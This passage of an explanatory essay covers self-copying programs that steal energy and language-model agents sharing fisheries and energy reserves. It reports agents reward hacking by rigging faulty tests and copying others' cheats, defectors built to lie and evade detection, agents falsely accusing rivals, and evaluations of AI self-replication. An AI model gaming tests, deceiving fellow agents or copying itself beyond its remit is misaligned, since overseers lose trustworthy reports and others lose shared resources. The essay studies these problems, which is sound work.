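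One available instruction steals energy. The thief keeps 80% of what it takes and the rest vanishes. Suppose copying takes 11 operations, the fewest that Jha and colleagues could manage when they wrote a copier by hand, and that a theft takes 16 units. A program's energy then changes over a round by:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals once |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
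| Program steals once | +25.8 | +9.8 |

Stealing gains a program an extra 12.8 units whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and defectors would usually be expected to take over a population that pairs up at random.

Over six million rounds, working copiers emerged from the random bytes, and stealing settled at a low level. This happened whether the researchers fixed the size of a theft or let the programs set it. Constant mutation might have been breaking the thieves' code, so Jha and colleagues also ran a test without mutation. They added a few copiers and a few thieves to a random population, and thieves stayed below 20%.

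"Cooperator" here means only a program that never steals; it still reproduces by erasing its partner. In one encounter the researchers recorded step by step, a cooperator with 200 units met a thief with 157. The thief stole twice and pulled ahead. But the cooperator had already overwritten the thief's first instruction, and when the thief looped back to steal again, the new code sent it to a stop command. The cooperator then began copying itself over the thief. This defense is closer to fighting than to restraint, and it works only because each program can write to the other's memory.

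### Does stealing starve the thief?

Jha and colleagues explain the low level of stealing partly by a starvation limit. Let ε be the energy each program receives, L the number of operations needed to copy itself, δ the amount it steals with each operation, and α the fraction of stolen energy it keeps. Each operation then removes 1 unit from the pair's shared total for the work and (1 − α)δ for the waste. The pair runs out before the thief has finished copying if

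2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

With the values above, the left side is 48 and the right side is 11(1 + 0.2δ), so any theft above about 17 units should be fatal. In the test without mutation, stealing did drop sharply when theft size rose from 16 to 32 units.

The limit is approximate and probably overstates the danger. It assumes that a thief can steal the full amount with every operation, but a partner with 24 units can lose only 24. A lone thief that took them all would waste 4.8, leaving more than enough for 11 operations. Programs can also save up to 255 units each. If the pair had saved 200 units between them, the limit would rise from 17 to about 108.

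Another of the paper's experiments allows a direct check. The researchers varied how much of the stolen energy a thief keeps, and for each value tried six sizes of theft, from 4 to 64 units. The formula predicts very different limits, but the average share of thieves barely changed:

| Stolen energy the thief keeps | Theft above which the formula predicts starvation | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|---|
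| 25% | 4.5 | 21% |
| 50% | 6.7 | 17% |
| 75% | 13.5 | 21% |
| 95% | 67 | 20% |

Five of the six sizes of theft should have been fatal in the top row, and none should have been in the bottom row. The thieves that took the most also didn't do worst. Thieves averaged 30% of the population when they took 64 units and 11% when they took 4. So starvation may stop some thieves, but it can't be the main reason they stayed a minority.

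### When copying comes before the theft pays

Jha and colleagues conclude that wasted energy alone is not enough. To find out what else matters, they built a simpler model with 1,000 agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects. When two cooperators meet, each gains 2 units of energy. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. Two defectors lose 0.5 each. In every encounter one agent overwrites the other, and each agent's chance of overwriting the other equals its share of the pair's total energy.

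The result depends on whether the model calculates the chance of winning before or after the theft. Suppose a cooperator and a defector meet with 10 units each. After the theft they have 8 and 13.5, so if the contest comes afterwards, the defector wins 63% of the time. Under this rule, defectors took over the whole population even though they were draining it.

If the agents' energy before the theft decides the contest, each has a 50% chance of winning. The winner's strategy then occupies both places and inherits both stores of energy, so it doesn't matter which one stole. Cooperators still gain energy when they meet each other, while defectors still lose it when they do, and cooperators took over. They also took over when copying came before any exchange of energy, because each agent then dealt only with a copy of itself or of its partner.

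The researchers next let agents inherit the timing rule along with the strategy. Cooperators won when two defectors who met lost energy or broke even. When two defectors gained 1 unit each, cooperators no longer won outright but kept a substantial share. Programs in the machine-code experiment could also evolve when and how they copied themselves, which may be why thieves did poorly there. The simple model makes this plausible, but nobody has shown that the evolved programs follow one of its rules.

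### Where the brake fails

The clearest case is a program that steals energy and can immediately use it to reproduce. In a variant of the machine-code experiment, the program with more energy always ran first, and the computer gave free energy only to programs with less than 128 units. When each theft took exactly 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population in one version. The free energy probably helped, because a robbed program could drop below 128 units and qualify for more, so theft brought new energy into the system as well as wasting some.

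In that variant, a program could also give energy to its partner, fall below the limit, collect the free energy and later get back the energy it had given. In another version, where the energy for each operation came from whichever program's memory was in use, sharing became dominant. Small changes in which program supplied the energy for an operation were therefore enough to switch a population from stealing energy to sharing it.

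Jha and colleagues also varied the energy allowance, trying 12, 16, 24, 32 and 64 units per round. When the allowance was too low, programs starved before they could copy themselves, and when it was too high, how they treated one another hardly mattered. The researchers chose 24 for the main runs so that social behaviour would matter, and the low level of stealing comes from those runs.

Jha and colleagues also gave some places more energy than others. Populations that mixed freely got stuck as simple copiers with little energy. Where programs met only their neighbours, more complex programs evolved in the rich areas and then spread into poorer areas. They describe the mixed populations as collapsing, but every loop splits back into two programs, so the number of programs never changed and the experiment can show a population losing its abilities but not dying out.

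Scarcity could even encourage joint work. In a further experiment, programs got most of their energy by doing sums, either alone or with a partner's number. Two programs that both worked alone received 120 units each, and two that both did the joint sum received 144 each. If one worked alone while its partner did the joint sum, it received 168 and the partner received 48. When free energy was very scarce, the programs came to favour the joint sum. Stealing rose for a while as they learned to do the joint sum, then fell back.

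A thief that copied itself in fewer operations would be harder to stop, because it could finish before its partner was drained. If copying took 3 operations instead of 11, even the starvation formula would allow thefts of up to 75 units. Thieves would also be harder to stop if the harm reached them later. In these experiments the thief is joined to its partner, so draining the partner harms the thief immediately. A program that could move its copies elsewhere before the energy ran out would be more like the viruses that leave a patch before destroying it.

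### Machines that build machines

Engineers have designed a cancer-inspired, or "oncomorphic", framework in which small neural networks copy themselves, mutate, move between tasks and draw resources from a finite shared reserve. In simulations, stronger selection produced more accurate final networks. Raising the basic copying rate changed the number of networks in each group but had little effect on accuracy, so the extra growth seems mostly to have redistributed resources. The simulations were short and measured how well the surviving networks performed, not whether a fast-copying lineage could exhaust the reserve.

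The "thought cancer" conjecture is that in any large group of robots that build more robots, some will eventually stop serving the group's goal without anyone noticing. If those robots can still reproduce, their lineage will starve the rest. The supporting argument is that immune systems have had more than 200 million years to eliminate cancer and have not done so. Under this conjecture, good defences might still delay the problem for long enough to be useful.

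The first premise is that a harmful variant will eventually appear. Tierra supports it, since parasites usually arose within the first few million instructions. But Ray had designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutation, and he noted that in ordinary machine code almost any random change breaks the program. Engineers can also check a copy against the original before switching it on. Depending on the error rate, a harmful variant could appear soon or, in practice, never. If one copy in a million went wrong in a dangerous way, a million copies would give a 63% chance of at least one harmful variant. If the rate were one in a thousand trillion, a billion copies would give a chance of one in a million.

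The variant must also pass on its fault. A robot whose goals shift after it sees something strange will still build normal robots if it works from the original blueprint. The fault spreads only if the robot copies its altered state or changes its neighbours' goals directly. AI agents can inherit altered instructions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new language-model agents received a mutated version of an existing agent's prompt, its written instructions. In one version of the market, the agents came to write less and answer less accurately, and on average 93% of the final population descended from a single founder. Without market selection, the largest family averaged 32%. A lineage of AI agents can evidently take over while doing its work worse, although this one was not cheating, because the market rewarded it.

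It is harder to judge whether such a lineage would escape notice. In Tierra, hosts evolved immunity to parasites and parasites evolved ways around it, and neither side won for good until the hyper-parasites appeared. Bodies usually hold cancer off until an animal is old enough to have bred, but they do not eliminate it. Faster copying leaves less time to respond, as growing numbers of harvesters do. If software doubled every hour, one copy would become a million in less than a day.

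*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) sets out an evaluation of whether today's AI systems would copy themselves while doing ordinary jobs, such as keeping an online service running. It distinguishes an agent's decision to copy itself from its success in making a working copy. An agent that adds a copy to handle extra traffic may be doing what its owner wants. It would become a cancerous agent only if its copies kept copying themselves faster than other agents could, at those agents' expense.

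These experiments give the least support to the conjecture's last step, that the lineage starves everyone else. Parasites never wiped out a community in Ray's account, and thieves could not shrink the population in Jha and colleagues' main runs. But in both experiments the computer kept supplying memory or energy whatever the programs did, much as the land at Aksum never lost its natural fertility. A fairer test would let the supply shrink when programs overuse it, and would let the programs copy themselves to new machines before it ran out.

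## AI agents sharing a resource

Most AI agents in experiments on shared resources do not reproduce. The researchers fix the number of agents at the start, so a greedy agent can take more than its neighbours but cannot leave more successors. The experiments therefore test overuse and the spread of behaviour, not replication. But many of them include a resource that can run out, which the self-copying programs lacked.

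### From a simulated orchard to a fishing lake

The early agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. In 2017 Pérolat and colleagues put such agents in a simulated orchard where apples grew back faster if other apples remained nearby. As the agents got better at gathering, they stripped the orchard. Later in training they learned to use a beam that temporarily removed rivals. The apples then lasted longer, though some agents got far more than others.

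Köster and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could punish one another for eating forbidden berries. The agents learned to enforce a ban on poisonous berries sooner when a harmless berry was forbidden too, because the pointless rule gave them more practice at punishing.

Language models can tackle such a problem from a written description. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses its catch, then sees what the others took and discusses it with them. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock never recovers. A run lasts up to 12 months.

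A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Five agents that keep to this catch 120 tons each in a year, whereas five that clear the lake in the first month get 20 each. Even a small monthly excess eventually empties the lake. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the lake refills to only 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents take all that remains in the third.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for the full year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month. A later replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also found that larger models did better.

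The researchers attribute most failures to poor foresight. When they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way, the resource lasted significantly longer. They also gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to agree on limits, then added a greedy newcomer. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, but the others persuaded it to take less.

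### One defector among four

Some newer models can sustain the basic fishery. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), groups of four GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini agents preserved the resource in every run. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also preserve it. In *Kant-Q* (2026), five agents that learn one action for all of them catch 120 tons each. But a model that preserves a fishery may still defect when there are no later rounds. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once.

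Kulshreshtha and colleagues then turned one of the four agents into a defector. Another model wrote several 12-month plans for it, discarded any that broke the rules, and scored the rest on expected gain, persuasiveness and difficulty of detection. After each month, it revised the top-scoring plan to fit what the other agents had done.

| Model | Average months survived, no defector | Average months survived, one defector | Runs lasting the year, no defector | Runs lasting the year, one defector |
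|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Only the cooperative agents running on the two GPT models survived every time, although the paper's summary attributes this result to cooperative agents in general. Mistral 7B agents ruined the resource in a month, even with no defector among them.

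The figures for groups with a defector are averages over six kinds of defector behaviour. Open greed and grabbing fish early caused the fastest collapses. Groups lasted longer when the defector lied about its intentions, and longest when it promised to punish overuse. In a sample plan, the punisher takes no more than 8 tons a month until somebody else takes more, then takes 40 every month for the rest of the run. This threat protects the lake only if everyone else stays within the limit, because carrying it out destroys the lake for everyone.

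In one of the greedy plans, the defector takes 25 tons a month. If the other three kept taking 10 each, the four of them would empty the lake in the fourth month. If the three cut their catches to 8 each, the total would be 49 tons and the lake would last. The defector would then catch about three times as much as each neighbour, so agents that only want to preserve the fish are easy to exploit.

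Kulshreshtha and colleagues also used language models to look for defectors. These caught some kinds of behaviour and largely missed others.

### Draining an energy reserve

A group can also ruin its resource when no member is greedier than the rest. In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four copies of one model each manage electricity for a user that generates some of its own. Each user needs 10 kilowatt-hours a night and has 7.25 left over from the day, so together they need 11 a night from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60, starts at 30, and replenishes fastest when half full, like the fish in the simple fishery.

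An agent could store energy in its own battery, contribute to the reserve, draw from it, or switch off some of its demand. The electricity grid supplied any remaining shortfall, which counted as a failure. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to keep its own service running and a warning that heavy use of the reserve could leave less for everyone later. The agents couldn't talk to one another or see what the others took.

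The researchers changed only how fast the reserve replenished. They ran each of three models ten times under each condition, for 24 rounds. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level:

| Most the reserve can replenish per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

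The agents kept the reserve healthy as long as it could replace the 11 units they needed. In the last row, they practically emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. An empty reserve does not replenish itself, so their earlier requests left them reliant on the grid. Each model used at least 93% of its grid energy in the second half of the run.

A small cut in demand would have prevented this. The gap between 11 and 9.17 is 1.83 units a round, or 0.46 per agent. Ignoring wear on the reserve, each agent could have closed its share of the gap by switching off about 5% of its nightly demand.

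Selfishness does not fully explain the failure either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what selfish users would do if they gave less weight to later rounds. If each round counted 95% as much as the one before, service twelve rounds away would count 54% as much as service now, and selfish users would preserve the reserve. At 90%, it would count only 28% as much, and they would drain it about as badly as the models did.

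The models therefore behaved as if they were impatient, but they may instead have been wrong about how the reserve replenishes or failed to account for one another's requests. Having the models reason for longer cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% in the harshest condition but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok.

### More sophisticated agents and a crowded resource

Scarcity also decides the outcome in Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). Seven agents repeatedly choose whether to try to use a resource that has room for only some of them, as drivers might choose whether to head for a charging station. If too many try, the system overloads. The capacity is the same in every round, so the agents cannot use the resource up.

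Johnson made the population of agents more sophisticated by mixing different models, letting agents learn from their results, and letting them form groups. The paper's title is misleading, because he did not compare clever models with less clever ones. All his models were tiny by current standards, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, mixing and learning led to more overloads than simple, independent agents caused. When there was room for well over half, the sophisticated populations almost never overloaded the system. Forming groups had a smaller effect, which helped when the resource was scarce and hurt slightly when it was plentiful.

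The agents that could form groups usually split into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over. Whenever all three members of a bloc act together, they overload a resource that has room for only two agents, but they fit if it has room for four.

The simple agents had an easily overlooked advantage in Johnson's comparison. He based each one's chance of trying to use the resource on its capacity, which the learning agents did not know. If there was room for two of the seven agents, each simple agent tried two times in seven. Even then, because they chose independently, they would overload the resource about 32% of the time.

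Johnson also reports that some agents do very well while the system fails, but counts staying away during an overload as a win. With room for only one agent, certain agents won 84% of rounds although the system overloaded in more than 91%. They must have won most of those rounds by staying away, which gave them nothing from the resource.

The evidence about stronger models is a single remark by Johnson, without figures, that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game. His main result concerns diversity and learning, so it doesn't establish that more capable models generally do worse when resources are scarce.

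### How cheating spreads

Even if the number of agents is fixed, a behaviour can multiply when agents copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how someone grades the work.

Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing the expected answer into the program.

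Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One example was enough for most agents to cheat, whereas people tend to copy majorities. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% when the record held no accepted cheat to 86% when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%.

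Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone with that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members working without it.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. For cheats that had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Acceptance seems to act as permission, but other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop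 the spread.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. When the record was empty, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. This effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so it seems to depend on what is in the current conversation.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of cheats on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. By the odds rule, the number of cheats per honest submission grew by about half each round, much more than the 10% advantage in the example of defectors taking over a population.

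Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents. Cheating spread somewhat further in networks with random links than in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, but 12 networks are too few to be sure of this. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 submissions on the networks' other problem was a cheat.

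Most of the experiments, including those on networks, used only GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Because models differ in this way, cheating might spread more slowly through a mixed team than through a team of identical agents.

### Warnings, fines and returned fish

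Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating in Vaid's silent networks, compared with 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings. Timing mattered most. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Talking also reduced overuse by 21% in GovSim, but it may fail against an agent that does not care what others say. In the fishing game in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one greedy outsider emptied the lake in two or three rounds despite social pressure. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 restrained the outsider by talking, and they did so only partly.

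The most effective remedy was a majority vote to return the offender's catch to the lake immediately. Groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times better with this rule, across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the fish later worked less well. This makes sense if the stock regrows in proportion to what is left, because a ton returned before the fish double becomes two tons, while expulsion returns none of the catch.

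Fines have worked less well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes language models playing a four-player public goods game with the same returns as Fehr and Gächter's. Being able to fine one another had raised contributions among people, but it slightly lowered them among the models, regardless of model size. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment. Unlike the students in Muscat or Athens, the models showed no sign of taking revenge.

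*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without, as in the experiment where nearly all the human players ended up choosing sanctions. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that ordinary language models contributed 69% to 94% of what they could, while models trained to reason at length contributed 27% to 63%, and some of these explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the reasoning models also tended to avoid paying for punishment. Better reasoning can therefore help a model foresee that a shared resource will run out, but also help it see that others could pay to protect it.

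### False accusations

Agents can use enforcement to attack others. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report rule-breakers in a fishery, a social media market and a contest between chatbots. Half the agents were bad actors. The researchers produced some by training a model on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the games, and others by prompting a model to win at all costs.

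Under the simplest rule, a single report was enough to remove an agent. In the market and the chatbot contest, agents trained to behave badly falsely accused their competitors, and the rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the trained agents' accusations were mostly true. Overfishing by one fisher harms the others, even selfish ones, so they have a reason to watch their neighbours, like the farmers of Valencia. But the agents prompted to win no matter what accused almost anyone, and the rule removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

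Having a small model check each report helped in all 12 combinations of game and bad actor. Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the check confirmed, f is the number the check rejected, and k sets how severe the penalty is. Every agent starts at 2/3. Each false report counts for more than the last, so an agent can't make up for regular lying with regular honesty. If k is 3, an agent with three true and three false reports falls to 0.21. If false reports counted no more than true ones, it would be at 0.56.

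A report from an agent with a low reputation no longer triggers a check unless others accuse the same target. The false accuser loses influence but stays in the game, much as a first offender in a well-run commons pays only a small fine. This rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false accusers outright worked better against the most abusive agents, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

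### Agents that write their own laws

Ostrom found that people who use a lasting commons usually help to make its rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave language models this power in a version of GovSim. Five agents wrote laws as short computer programs, saw a preview of the effects, and voted. A law could limit catches, move savings from one agent to another or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, and one that could not cover this from its catch or savings starved. Rehm ran eight models five times under each condition and counted how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

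| Catch the lake could sustain by the end | Needed by five agents | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there were enough fish for everyone, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Laws had almost no effect when fish were scarce.

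In the last row, 28 units is exactly enough for four agents. The models often proposed expelling members to save the rest, but then voted against it. Across all conditions, only 1.6% of expulsion laws passed when the preview named who would be expelled. In a controlled test of one law, 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round. Most voters described the delayed removal in their own words, so ignorance of it does not explain the difference.

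Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised survival in the harshest condition from 2.5% to 27.5%. The treasury could cover a gap of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, so in most of the successful runs all five agents stayed. Letting the models reason for longer raised survival by the same amount, but every group that survived did so by removing members. When one agent could enact laws alone, survival reached only 15%, so voting was not the only obstacle.

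### From simple games to working systems

Small changes in wording had large effects in these experiments. When food was scarcest in Rehm's test, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after one about self-interest. A figure such as Vaid's 94% therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions and can't be used to predict how other systems will behave. But deployed agents also follow written instructions, and the people writing those instructions may not realise how much a stray sentence can change the agents' behaviour. In Vaid's experiment, the sentence about accepted code was an ordinary description of how a test system works.

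A larger limitation is how researchers create the defectors. *The Subtle Art of Defection* measures how much damage a deliberately designed defector does, but not how often one would appear on its own. Ye and Steinhardt's specially trained agents are better evidence that defectors can arise by accident, because they made false accusations that nobody had taught them to make.

The games also leave out conditions that could help or hurt a real group. GovSim's lake can recover from half empty in a month, while many real resources take years. The agents sharing the energy reserve could not discuss their use, whereas a company could set quotas or cut off a program that uses too much. Most tests also tell agents exactly how their actions will be rewarded. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulation that is closer to how defection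 spreads among people. It has no such explicit rewards, and its agents copy successful neighbours and punish those who break shared norms.

AI agents have already copied misconduct outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes AI agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make unproven statements pass the automatic check. The system stored that agent's fake proofs in a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. About a quarter of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or complained, according to the technology site tbreak, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

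In another case, agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly the cheating spread, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding which agents would see a cheat. Investigators of a real incident would need to know what each agent was doing before it saw the others' messages.
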